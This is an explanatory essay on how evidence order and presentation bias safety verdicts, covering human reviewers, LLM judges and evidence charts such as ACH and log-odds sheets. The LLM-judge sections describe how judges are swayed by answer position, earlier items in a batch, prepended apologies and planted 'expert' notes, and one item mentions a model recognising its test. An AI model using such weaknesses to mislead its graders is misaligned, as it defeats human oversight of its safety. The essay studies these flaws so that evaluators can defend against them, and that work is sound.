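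How much to discount an old result depends on how likely it is that the change broke the link between the two versions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a red-team failure has a 10% chance of appearing in a safe model and a 60% chance in an unsafe one, for a ratio of 1/6. The failure occurred on an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training), and the reviewer thinks there is an even chance that later training made it irrelevant. In that case it would have been equally likely, say 35%, whether the current model is safe or not. The ratio for the current model is then

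$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.35}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.35} = \frac{0.225}{0.475} \approx \frac{1}{2.1}$$

The old failure still counts against safety, but much less. The reviewer should discount it by the same amount whether it appears on the first page or the last.

Letting earlier beliefs fade gives less weight to older draws, which is an error if the box of beads never changes. But if someone might have swapped the box, older draws are less informative, and a weight below 1 on the earlier belief can be correct. Ashinoff and colleagues mention theories that people neglect old information because they perceive the world as changeable. If so, a habit that suits a changing world would cause mistakes in laboratory tasks with a fixed box, and also in reviews of a fixed model.

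Publication dates can mislead reviewers. OpenAI reported a scope result of 0% for GPT-6 Astra, and AISI later reported 29.2%. A reviewer could reasonably give AISI's result more weight because AISI is independent, or less because the standard safeguards were off. But the later publication date is not a reason to do either. AISI tested the model before release, so the delay is not evidence that the model had changed.

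Later tests can also be informative because evaluators often design them in response to earlier ones. After a failure, they may run a follow-up aimed at the same weakness. A pass on that test is stronger evidence about the weakness than a pass on a general benchmark, but it may be weaker evidence if the developer trained the model on very similar cases. The reviewer needs the history to tell which applies, so removing dates from a file to prevent recency bias would also remove evidence.

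### Experts who can reread the file

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from order effects, and it can change what influences them. *Tax Professionals Belief Revision* (Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts) studied how tax professionals revised their beliefs about ambiguous tax treatments. The order of the information affected experienced professionals, while the client's preference did not. Inexperienced professionals showed the reverse pattern. Perhaps order affected the experienced professionals more because they paid more attention to the evidence.

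The evidence on doctors is less settled. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Bergus and colleagues that found a recency effect among family physicians making a diagnosis. Heard and colleagues re-examined the method in 2018 with different presentation formats and found no order effect. They suggested that an initial judgment in one of the earlier experiments might have served as an anchor.

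Being able to reread earlier evidence probably reduces recency effects less than one would hope. They appeared even when people could take the booklets home and when the beads stayed on the screen. They also appeared in the study with ticks and crosses, where people could look at every result for as long as they wanted, though they gave their final belief on a separate page and may have had good reason to favour the latest study. None of these experiments required people to go back and weigh the earlier items again. A reviewer who rereads a file only to confirm a verdict already in mind may not correct much either, particularly if the coherence shifts described earlier have changed how strong each item seems.

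Professional safety review differs from these experiments in ways that could reduce the effect. Reviewers may spend days or weeks on one model, while the Polish participants spent 20 to 50 minutes on all their cases. Reviewers also know more about the tests and often work in teams whose members have read different parts of the evidence first. But the experiments most often found recency under conditions that reviewers also face. Reviewers' material arrives over months, they often write interim assessments, and new results can contradict a published verdict.

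An experiment to settle the matter would need about 50 reviewers for each order to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, if each reviewer judged one file. This estimate assumes that order affects safety reviewers as strongly as it did the judges, and that their ratings vary as much as in the Polish study, where ratings of the first half of a case had a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recruiting that many reviewers would be hard in a field with a few dozen organisations. Fewer would be enough if each reviewer judged several files, some in each order, as the Polish participants did.

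## When language models do the judging

Order experiments are easier to run on a language model than on fifty safety reviewers, because the same model can judge the same file hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts. Researchers have run many of these experiments on models, and the results matter for safety verdicts because evaluators now do much of their grading with LLM judges, large language models that rate or classify the behaviour of AI systems.

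### What LLM judges do

An LLM judge may score transcripts one at a time. A refusal benchmark can produce thousands of answers, and the judge labels each one harmful or acceptable. If the transcript records an agent's work, the judge may have tools to inspect the files or databases the agent changed. In other tests, the judge picks the safer of two answers to the same prompt, and evaluators report how often each model wins. An LLM judge can also summarise many results into a verdict, much as Claude reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment in August.

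The order of the material can affect a language model's judgments in different ways depending on its task, though people often call all of these effects "position bias" or "order effects". A judge that compares two answers may favour one because it comes first, or because it comes second. When a judge labels many transcripts in one conversation, the earlier transcripts may affect the later labels. A judge that weighs several pieces of evidence about one case may reach a different verdict if their order changes. A remedy for one of these problems often doesn't fix the others.

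### Position in a pair

Evaluators test whether a judge favors a position by showing it the same two answers twice, with the order swapped. LechMazur (2026) posted results in April from a benchmark of this kind, in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of one story. The median model changed its choice after the swap in 45% of decisive pairs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%.

Lightly edited versions of a story are close to a tie, so these figures probably overstate the problem for answers that clearly differ in safety. A judge that chose at random would reverse itself in half the pairs, so the median of 45% could come mostly from random choices, but 66% suggests a real bias toward one position.

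The most direct evidence on safety judgments comes from *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), which tested 11 judges, all older models from 2023 and 2024, on 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. Swapping the order of the two answers changed one model's measured win rate by up to 29 percentage points. GPT-4o passed an easy check, showing no preference for a position when the two answers were identical, but in a more realistic test, swapping answers from different models moved the win rates from its judgments by 15 points.

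The judges also had preferences unrelated to order. The researchers copied a harmful answer and began the copy with an apology for being unable to respond. The harmful text stayed the same, so the correct judgment was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured the copy with the apology almost every time. When the two answers came from different models, the apology had less effect, with shifts of up to 15 points. Judges that agreed more often with human raters were not necessarily more robust, so a high agreement rate doesn't show that a judge is responding to the harm itself. These models are obsolete and the exact figures are only of historical interest, but evaluators could run the same checks on any current judge.

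### Earlier items in the same conversation

Evaluators often have a model judge many items in one conversation because it costs less. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested whether earlier judgments affect later ones. The study made 84,088 calls to twelve models from five providers. The models judged, yes or no, whether some code was ready for production, a forum comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared in a conversation with no history, and also after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or evenly split.

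The overall effect was d = −0.17 (the average shift divided by its standard deviation), with a 95% confidence interval of −0.21 to −0.13. Temkit translates this into about five percentage points. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the judge's most common answer differed from its most common answer in a clean conversation. The share was 29% for code review and 6% for meals.

Judges' answers shifted more than twice as much on items they answered inconsistently in clean conversations as on items they always answered the same way (d = −0.36 against −0.15). This is a problem because a fair judge is most useful in borderline cases. Mostly negative histories shifted answers about 1.5 times as far as mostly positive ones, and five earlier turns had about as much effect as fifty. The effect was half as large in GPT-5.2 as in the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano, but was still d = −0.17.

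Histories shift judges' answers, but the direction of the shift is less clear. Temkit concludes that histories push judges towards "no", but by the paper's own definitions, every kind of history made them more inclined to say "yes". For mostly negative and balanced histories, the score is the change in the share of "no" answers, which fell by 11 points (−0.113) and 10 points (−0.101) respectively. For mostly positive histories, the score is the change in the share of "yes" answers, which rose by 5 points. The paper's examples also show a shift towards "yes". In a clean conversation, GPT-4.1 Nano called the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" inappropriate ten times out of ten. After a mostly negative history, it called the same comment appropriate ten times out of ten.

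If the definitions are right, the average shift is about nine points towards "yes", and the five-point figure comes from averaging scores that run in opposite directions. An evaluator who grades harmful transcripts in batches should then worry more about leniency than harshness.

Contrast may explain why the shift was larger after negative histories, since a rude remark looks mild after a run of threats. But it can't explain why positive histories also raised the share of "yes" answers, so making earlier judgments seems to have an effect whatever their content. When Temkit replaced fifty balanced judgments with fifty trivia questions in the code-review domain, the shift fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

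These figures also weaken the paper's conclusion that the position of biased answers in the history doesn't matter. Fifty-turn histories containing five "no"-heavy turns moved the same two models by 36 to 39 points on average, whether the five came at the start, at the end, or spread throughout. But the other 45 turns were balanced judgments, and a history made only of those moved the two models by about as much, so the five biased turns may have added almost nothing in any position.

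Temkit wrote the test items and could not classify about 7% of the answers as yes or no. Depending on what those answers would have been, the overall effect could be anywhere from d = −0.03 to −0.32. It seems safe to conclude that history changes some verdicts, but someone else should repeat the study before evaluators rely on the exact figures.

### The order of evidence within one case

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the six criminal cases from the Polish study of order effects. The table shows how much higher the final guilt rating was on the ten-point scale when the incriminating part came last.

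| Who rated | Final rating only | Final rating after an interim rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Human participants | 0.84 | 1.77 |

Both models showed a recency effect, but it was much weaker in GPT-5.2 than in people. In people, giving an interim rating amplified the effect of the later evidence, but the pattern in the models was less simple. In GPT-4o, an interim rating raised the final guilt rating in both orders, by 0.7 points when the exonerating evidence came last and by 1.3 when the incriminating evidence did. In GPT-5.2, it raised the final rating only when the incriminating evidence came last.

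The researchers also tried telling the models to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify the rating. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by about 0.3 points, while telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by about 0.4. No instruction removed the effect. The models had to answer with only a number, so models that write out their reasoning first might show a smaller effect.

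Some language models give more weight to evidence that comes first. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a test that put the same piece of evidence in first, fourth, seventh or tenth place among neutral filler. In four models, the evidence moved the stated belief most when it came first. Written reasoning reduced this primacy effect in both model pairs that allowed a comparison. These results don't contradict those from the Polish cases, which set two strong, opposing blocks of evidence against each other instead of placing a single item among filler. But an evaluator can't correct for order by assuming that judges always give too much weight to the evidence that comes last.

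Newer models still change their answers when the order of evidence changes. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (May 2026), Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli tested 18 models that handle both text and images. They showed each question in six orders and counted a flip if any order produced a different answer. When they reordered passages of evidence, Gemini-Pro 3.1 flipped on 13% of questions, ChatGPT 5.5 on 23% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 24%. The smallest model flipped on 72%. Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers repeated one order six times with two Gemini models. Reordering caused substantially more flips than repetition in the settings they checked.

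These were factual questions, not safety verdicts, and one reordering would cause fewer flips than six. But the result probably applies to safety verdicts to some extent, since *Predictable Compression Failures* reports similar instability when models decide whether evidence supports a claim or whether something passes a test. Paruchuri and colleagues also found that the risk of a flip was 9 to 62 percentage points higher than the models' stated confidence implied, so an evaluator can't identify the unstable verdicts just by asking the judge for its confidence.

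One cause is that most language models process each word using only the words before it. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that models scored more than 14 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions when the background text came before the question and answer options than when it came after. The paper attributes the gap to this design, because a model processes the options without access to any text that follows them. Similarly, a model judging a file of results processes the first result without access to later ones that might qualify it.

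### A verdict already in the prompt

An LLM judge often receives someone else's conclusion along with the transcript, such as a label from a first screening. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when that conclusion is wrong. The four judges tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, could run code and query databases to check an agent's work. The researchers took the majority of three verdicts on each item, then added a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

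An expert's review is evidence, and the judge didn't know that this one was invented, so deferring to it can be reasonable. But the review's weight should depend on what else the judge has seen. In one example, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without the expert's note, the judge checked the records and passed the work. With the note, it ran similar checks, found that all 200 records had arrived, and still failed the work in deference to the expert. After a direct count, an unexplained contrary opinion should hardly change the odds that the work was done correctly.

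Brown and colleagues classify 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's as this kind of over-trust. In the rest, the judge invented support for the note or stopped investigating too early. A panel of language models made these classifications, so the percentages include some judge error too. The two Claude judges reversed more often when they investigated longer. This doesn't necessarily mean that investigation makes them more suggestible, because difficult cases probably take longer to check and are easier to get wrong.

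### What the remedies leave uncorrected

The simplest way to keep earlier items from influencing a model's later judgments is to judge each item in a new conversation, as Temkit recommends, though this costs more. The judge can still be biased by an item's position in a pair, the order of evidence within a long transcript, or a misleading note in the prompt. Separate conversations also don't help when the judge has to weigh many results together, since it must then see them all.

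A new call can still help such a judge update. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) compares two ways of handling conflicts between a model's earlier reasoning and the current evidence. When gpt-oss-20b continued from the old reasoning, it followed the current evidence in 24% of conflicts, compared with 78% when a separate call received the same reasoning and evidence. So an evaluator with a new test result would do better to start a new call than to continue the old conversation. But the old conclusion may still influence some answers, and irrelevant passages reduced the improvement.

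For pairs, the evaluator can run both orders and count a win only if the judge picks the same answer twice. This stops position from deciding the winner, but at the median rate in LechMazur's benchmark it would leave almost half the comparisons without one. It also doesn't correct a judge's preference for apologies, which stays the same in either order. Evaluators can similarly vary yes-or-no questions by reversing the answer options or the wording. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) attributes a bias in yes-or-no answers to the format of the question rather than to any shift in moral judgment.

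Swapping becomes harder with more pieces of evidence, because ten results have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Evaluators can sample a few orders and average the verdicts. In tests by Paruchuri and colleagues, three orders exposed most of the unstable answers found with six. But this method doesn't work for the steps of an agent's transcript, because reordering them changes what happened.

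Interleaving means mixing items that should pass with items that should fail, to prevent long runs of similar verdicts. Temkit tried it with three small models that judged 21 items in one conversation. In a sorted batch, with the good items first, "no" answers rose from 7% to 100% by the fourteenth item. This rise is weak evidence of drift, because a perfect judge would also say "no" more often as the items got worse. The mixed batch showed no reliable drift, but its answers differed from clean ones by about 12 points on average, compared with 1.5 for the sorted batch. Interleaving seems to have spread the error evenly without removing it.

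Having several judges vote works well if their errors are independent. If each of three judges is wrong 15% of the time, the majority is then wrong about 6% of the time, but if all three make the same mistakes, it is still wrong 15% of the time. In the experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, nine of the 11 judges clearly favoured an answer with an apology over the same answer without one, so most juries from that group would have shared this bias. The judges differed in which answer position they preferred, so those biases could partly cancel out. The researchers found that carefully chosen juries agreed better with people and were more robust than single judges, but even the best juries remained sensitive to such superficial features.

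Brown and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 with four remedies for misleading notes. Because a contradicting note is sometimes right, they counted both the correct verdicts it made wrong and the wrong verdicts it corrected.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts broken | Wrong verdicts repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Tell the judge not to defer to stated verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Require specific evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
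| Add guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Audit "fail" verdicts for specific evidence | 16% | 29% |

The researchers stress that the strongest remedies also prevent many useful corrections. For an accurate judge, the remedies still do more good than harm. Suppose a judge is right on 90 items out of 100 and a note contradicts each verdict. Without a remedy, the notes make about 16 correct verdicts wrong and correct 3 wrong ones. With the plain instruction not to defer, they make 4 or 5 wrong and correct 1. The instruction would probably work less well against kinds of notes its author hadn't anticipated.

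### From single items to a pooled score

A pooled score can hide these shifts. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), models answered questions about contracts under slightly different conditions. Between two of the conditions, Qwen-3.5-9B changed 15 of 90 answers, but its score rose by only one correct answer, because eight changes corrected a mistake and seven introduced one. The changes don't always balance, as when Claude Haiku changed 14 answers between another two conditions, 12 of them for the worse.

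In safety tests balance is unlikely, because harmful transcripts are usually much rarer than acceptable ones. Let *q* be the true share of harmful transcripts, *m* the share of harmful ones that the judge passes, and *f* the share of acceptable ones that it flags. The reported harm rate is then

$$r = q\,(1-m) + (1-q)\,f$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of transcripts are harmful and the judge misses 15% of those. If it never flags an acceptable transcript, the reported rate is 1.7%. If it also flags 1% of the acceptable transcripts, which make up 98% of the total, the reported rate is 2.7%.

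More transcripts don't solve this problem. Going from 2,000 transcripts to 20,000 cuts the standard error from about 0.3 percentage points to 0.1, but the judge's error stays the same size. Two equally safe models could also receive scores of 1.7% and 2.7% because an evaluator graded one model's transcripts in batches and each of the other's in a new conversation. Transcripts graded in the same batch also have correlated errors, like test questions written from one template. With batches of 50 and a correlation of 0.05 between errors, 2,000 transcripts carry about as much information as 580 independent ones.

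Random judge errors also weaken evidence. Suppose the behavioural test in the invented dossier depends on one LLM verdict, and the judge reverses 15% of passes and 15% of fails. The pass rate falls from 90% to 78% for safe models and rises from 45% to 46.5% for unsafe ones, so the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 2 to about 1.7. If the same judge also graded both refusal benchmarks, a good score on one does less to corroborate a good score on the other, because a preference for apologies could have raised both.

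An evaluator can correct a pooled score by having people label a sample of the transcripts and estimating *m* and *f* from it:

$$q = \frac{r - f}{1 - m - f}$$

With the numbers above, this turns the reported 2.7% back into 2%. The labelled transcripts need to go through the judge under the same conditions as the rest, because a judge's error rates in clean conversations may not hold in batches. The sample also has to be large. If the judge raises no false alarms in 300 acceptable transcripts, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is still about 1%, which is half the harm rate the evaluator is trying to measure. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such transcripts with no false alarms.

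## Whether evidence charts improve judgment

After correcting the errors in each score, a reviewer still has to combine the scores with the rest of the evidence. Lawyers and intelligence analysts have long tried to make this easier with evidence charts, which are tables or diagrams that set out the evidence before anyone gives a verdict. A chart usually gives each item a row and records which conclusion the item favours, how strongly it does so, how reliable its source is and how it depends on other items. Some charts also keep a running total.

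The best-known evidence chart has done badly in trials, where people using it sometimes did worse than people given no instructions.

### Diagrams, matrices and score sheets

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore introduced his diagrams of legal proof in 1913. The user first makes a numbered list of the testimony, circumstances and inferences in a case. The proposition to prove goes at the top, and lines run up to it from the evidence through each inference. Different symbols distinguish testimony from circumstances, and corroboration from explanations that would weaken an item. The user then marks how far they believe each part. The method uses no arithmetic, so the final verdict is still a holistic judgment.

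The diagram would be most useful to a safety reviewer for showing which pieces of evidence depend on the same assumption. A refusal benchmark and a behavioural test, for example, both connect to the claim that a model is safe through the assumption that the model would behave the same way outside a test. The reviewer can see that if this assumption fails, both pieces of evidence weaken. Many safety cases use similar diagrams.

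The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed, uses a matrix instead. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe the steps as a common software tool implements them:

1. List the hypotheses in columns, so that exactly one of them must be true, and the items of evidence in rows.
2. Rate each item's reliability, and then its relevance, as high, medium or low.
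3. Rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from "very inconsistent" to "very consistent".
4. Add up the inconsistency scores in each column. The hypothesis with the least inconsistency is the most probable.

An item rated high for reliability and relevance gets −2 if it is inconsistent with a hypothesis and −4 if very inconsistent. Lower ratings shrink these scores, and the lowest reduce them to −0.5 and −1. "Consistent" and "very consistent" both score zero, because Heuer held that evidence can disprove a hypothesis but can't confirm it.

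A log-odds score sheet applies Bayes' rule directly. The reviewer enters the prior odds in the first row and a likelihood ratio for each item below, all as logarithms, and adds them up. In Turing's decibans, each entry is

$$10 \times \log_{10} LR$$

so a ratio of 10 scores 10, a ratio of 2 scores about 3, and a ratio of 1/2 scores about −3. Unlike ACH, the sheet counts evidence for a claim as well as evidence against it.

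### The five-item dossier on a chart

Here is the invented dossier as a score sheet, with even prior odds. Positive numbers favour safety.

| Item | Entry on its own | Reliability and dependence | Revised entry | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refusal benchmark | +4.8 | | +4.8 | 4.8 |
| B: behavioural test | +3.0 | Model recognised the test | +0.8 | 5.6 |
| C: red-team finding | −7.8 | | −7.8 | −2.2 |
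| D: capability test | +6.0 | 400 attempts, but at only 16 tasks | +6.0 | 3.8 |
| E: second refusal benchmark | +4.8 | Largely repeats A | +0.8 | 4.6 |

The entries on their own add up to 10.8 decibans, which corresponds to the naive 92% probability of safety. The revised entries add up to 4.6 decibans, or 74%.

This layout guards against several of the errors described earlier. Because the entries are added rather than averaged, a weak positive entry can't lower the total, and the order of the rows doesn't affect it. If the reviewer later softens the red-team finding from a ratio of 1/6 to 1/2 because of the good results, the entry has to change from −7.8 to −3.0, and a colleague can see the change and ask why it was made.

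The note on item D also suggests that its ratio of 4 is too high, which the running total doesn't show. There were so few tasks that the confidence interval for the model's success rate included the danger threshold. With a ratio of 2, the total falls to 1.6 decibans and the probability to 59%.

The chart includes only what people think to enter. Someone has to notice that E repeats A, and an empty cell could mean that the reviewer found nothing or forgot to check. A test that the developer ran but never reported has no row. The single column of ratios also doesn't distinguish between the different ways a model might be unsafe.

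Two reviewers who agree about every result in this dossier can also get opposite verdicts from ACH, because its instructions don't define "inconsistent". Suppose both rate every item as highly reliable and relevant, and both call the red-team finding very inconsistent with "safe", which gives "safe" a score of −4. If the first reviewer calls each of the four good results inconsistent with "not safe", that hypothesis scores −8 and the matrix favours "safe". But 30% of unsafe models pass the first refusal benchmark, so the second reviewer could fairly call a pass consistent with both hypotheses. If the second reviewer treats all four good results this way, "not safe" scores zero and the matrix favours it.

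### Trials of the ACH matrix

Intelligence services adopted techniques like ACH without much testing. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) describes a "goodness heuristic", in which people assume a technique is good because it seems good when they imagine using it. Heuer defended structured techniques by arguing that they almost certainly do no harm and probably help.

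In the most relevant trial, 50 intelligence analysts judged four hypotheses using 12 items of evidence. Half had been trained in ACH and told to use it. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) reported in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that the trained analysts were no more accurate than the others and reasoned less consistently. They were also less likely to use the base rates, meaning how common each possibility was before any specific evidence.

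In this trial, 80% of the control group turned the text into a similar matrix on their own, so the result doesn't show that analysts do better without a chart. Most of the trained group broke ACH's rule by counting supporting evidence as well. The trial mainly compared analysts trained to draw a matrix with analysts who drew one without training, and the training seems to have made judgment slightly worse.

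Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH on evidence with uncertain sources, which is closer to real intelligence work. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six invented cases. In each, a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check with one answer described as "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants with ratings for reliability and credibility. One group read a single slide about ACH and then used it with further instructions at each step, while the other group used no particular method.

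The researchers never said who the suspects really were, so they couldn't measure accuracy. They measured coherence, or how well each person's answers fitted together. Before the cases, participants stated what probability they attached to each phrase and rating. Suppose someone took "likely" to mean 75%, and thought the weakest informant would be right 55% of the time and the best one 95%. If the background check and the weak informant both suggest a street artist, and the best informant says gang member, the odds on gang member are

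$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75} \times \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 5.2$$

or a probability of 84%. The researchers could compare this with the person's actual answer.

ACH didn't bring participants' answers closer to their own implied probabilities. The answers differed from these by 31 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. In both groups, the two probabilities for a case typically added up to more than 100%, averaging 113% to 121% depending on the strength of the evidence. Participants were also far too cautious. According to Bayes' rule, their answers should have been 33 points away from 50% on average, but they were only 13 points away after being scaled to add up to 100%.

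The six cases formed three pairs. Within each pair, the same evidence pointed in opposite directions, so a consistent judge would give mirror-image answers. The average discrepancy was 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a small difference on the edge of statistical significance. ACH's extra steps may have given people more chances to be inconsistent.

Participants also filled in the matrix badly. An item they had considered no more reliable than a coin toss should have favoured neither hypothesis, but in the matrix it favoured the hypothesis it named, with about 32% of the effect of an item they had considered certain. Three such items could therefore nearly cancel one that participants had considered certain. The researchers didn't collect these ratings from the control group, so ACH may not have caused the error, but it didn't prevent it.

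This was a short task with little training, and participants' sense of what "likely" means may have shifted between the first questions and the cases, so by itself it would be a weak reason to reject ACH. But Karvetski and Mandel summarise other trials that also count against ACH. In one, people judged the same hypotheses before and after using ACH, and their probabilities became less coherent. Judgments averaged across people were also less accurate after ACH than before. Whitesmith found in a 2019 study that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of an item's position in the sequence.

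The order of the evidence can still affect the total because the matrix fixes only how the ratings are added. A reader who has already started to favour one hypothesis can rate the next item in its favour, much as mock jurors' views of the evidence shifted to fit their verdict.

Many of these trials come from a small, overlapping group of researchers who have criticised ACH for years. Dhami and colleagues also describe a separate trial by Maegherman and colleagues, in which 191 law students judged how likely a suspect was to be guilty. The trial found no difference between the ACH group and a group given brief information about cognitive bias. However, only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix, and both groups already preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so there was little bias for ACH to remove.

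### Rows, columns and stories

Part of the trouble may come from the layout. ACH puts the hypotheses in columns, so a reader who wants all the evidence on one hypothesis has to read down the page and remember the rest. Dhami and colleagues gave 161 university staff and students charts with the consistency ratings already filled in. One group saw the ACH layout, another saw the hypotheses in rows, and a third read a paragraph about each hypothesis.

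The researchers designed the main task so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, while people who used the contrary evidence would choose B.

| Layout | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses in columns (ACH) | 62% | 38% |
| Hypotheses in rows | 39% | 61% |
| Paragraphs | 67% | 33% |

Turning the matrix on its side made people more likely to use contrary evidence, but no better at responding to the credibility of the evidence. About three-quarters of the people in each group whose answers allowed this test changed their choice when the credibility ratings changed. The task had no true answer, so the result shows only how people used the evidence. Participants had an average age of 20, and 90% were women. Someone should repeat the study before organisations redesign their forms.

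Professionals may not need this help. In a second study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets used the ACH layout without training in the method, and 66% balanced supporting and contrary evidence. Of these, 98% responded correctly to credibility, compared with three of the nine participants who counted only contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result does not support ACH's scoring rule.

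A chart may also be the wrong format for some judgments. *Does Evidence Presentation Format Affect Judgment?* (1998) compared eight ways of presenting facts about marathon runners: a table of numbers, a brief text, a longer biographical story and five types of bar graph. Participants predicted finishing times from the runners' ages, training, motivation and earlier performance. The text and the story led to the most accurate predictions, and participants who read either one relied more on motivation and earlier performance.

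Unlike the graffiti and hypothesis tasks, this experiment had correct answers, so it is better evidence about accuracy. Prose helped here because it drew attention to facts that predicted the times. Writing stories about models may not help evaluators in the same way, because a vivid account of one incident in a system card could draw attention away from thousands of uneventful runs.

### One item at a time

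A simpler remedy than a chart is to make an estimate from the first item, then adjust it for the next. The experiments on diamond prices and fuel economy mentioned earlier tested this with 98 jewellers and car salespeople in Singapore, and with students. In one condition, a jeweller saw a diamond's weight and colour together and estimated its price. In the other, the jeweller estimated the price from the weight, then saw the colour and revised the estimate. Each person judged 50 diamonds or cars each way and learned the true answer after every estimate.

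Three of the four professional groups were more accurate on average when they adjusted in steps. The fourth, jewellers, was already very accurate and didn't improve. People who did worst when they saw both facts at once gained the most, but some of that gain is expected, because anyone who had an unlucky block of judgments would tend to do better in the other. The results for students are cleaner because the researchers assigned them to the conditions at random. Students who worked in steps were more accurate than those who didn't, and about as accurate as professionals who saw both facts at once. Working in steps mainly made people apply their own rules more consistently.

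In the last experiment, with 192 students, the gain appeared when weight came first but not when colour did. Weight is a much better guide to price than colour. A reviewer could apply this by starting with the most informative item in a file instead of the first one.

These results seem to conflict with the murder-case experiment, where rating every piece of evidence produced a recency effect. But the tasks differ in at least two ways. The jewellers estimated a quantity from two facts in a fixed order, while the jurors weighed opposing cases. The jewellers also learned the right price each time, so they could correct a bad habit. Safety reviewers are more like the jurors, and rarely find out whether a verdict was right. They may do better to score each item separately and leave the overall verdict until the end, but none of these experiments tested that.

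### Changing the order

If the order of evidence distorts verdicts, one possible remedy is to change the order. In *Do People Experience Cognitive Biases while Searching for Information?*, Lau and Coiera (2007) reported that people who searched for information online showed order effects and anchoring, a tendency to stick to the answer they had before the search. They then built two search interfaces to counter these biases and tested them on 227 undergraduates, who answered health questions using a search engine (*Can Cognitive Biases during Consumer Health Information Searches Be Reduced*, 2009).

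Students who used the interface that rearranged the documents showed no significant order effect (p = 0.34), but their answers were not significantly more accurate (p = 0.23). The other interface was meant to reduce anchoring by asking users to sort documents into evidence for and against an answer, but anchoring persisted. These results don't show that the first interface works better, because the two had different aims. The second result is still a reason for caution about evidence charts, since most of them start by requiring users to sort evidence into "for" and "against".

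Extra information can also weaken an order effect. Among 663 women at high risk of breast cancer who used a decision aid about the drug tamoxifen, those who read about its risks first thought more favourably of it than those who read about its benefits first. The difference disappeared among women who also received information about competing health risks. Perhaps these women judged the drug against the other risks and relied less on what they had read last.

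A safety team could also give the file to two reviewers in opposite orders and average their verdicts. In the earlier example of the belief-adjustment model, the two orders gave beliefs of 0.32 and 0.68, which average to 0.50, exactly what Bayes' rule requires. The exact match depends on the symmetry of that example, but opposite errors should partly cancel in other cases too. Averaging won't remove errors that both reviewers make, such as counting the second refusal benchmark in full.

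### How a chart can mislead

A chart that everyone fills in carefully can still give the wrong answer if its scale is too narrow. For the graffiti suspect, the background check and the weak informant score 4.8 and 0.9 decibans for street artist, while the best informant scores 12.8 for gang member. In Karvetski and Mandel's worked example of ACH for this case, the scores are −2 and −0.5 against gang member and −4 against street artist. The best informant counts for more than twice as much as the other two items together in decibans, but only 1.6 times as much in ACH. ACH cannot record evidence stronger than −4, which is a serious flaw if one reproduced failure nearly settles a question.

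The totals in this example are −2.5 for gang member and −4 for street artist. They are less precise than they look because they depend on coarse ratings. If the user changes the background check's reliability from medium to high and the best informant's relevance from high to medium, the totals become −3.5 and −3, and the ranking reverses. ACH also doesn't convert a gap of 1.5 points into a probability. Karvetski and Mandel's participants had to guess the conversion, and the probabilities they gave tended to stay close to 50%.

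A log-odds sheet has the opposite weakness, because it produces an exact-looking probability even when every ratio is a guess.

Double counting is a problem for both methods because people tend to score each row separately. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which two pieces of evidence always agreed, so the second added nothing once people knew the first. People who used ACH tended to rate them as if they were independent. When the researchers made the repetition more obvious, the error got worse, perhaps because people took the matching pattern as a cue to give both rows the same rating. A dependence column might prevent this, but only if it changes the score, so that two overlapping benchmarks don't both stay at +4.8.

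Base rates are easy to leave out because they don't come from any test. A log-odds sheet has a row for the prior odds, but an ACH user would have to enter the base rate as another item of evidence, and the analysts in the trial tended not to use base rates. A safety reviewer who fills in a matrix for a new model could likewise score every test result and never record how often similar models later turned out to have serious problems.

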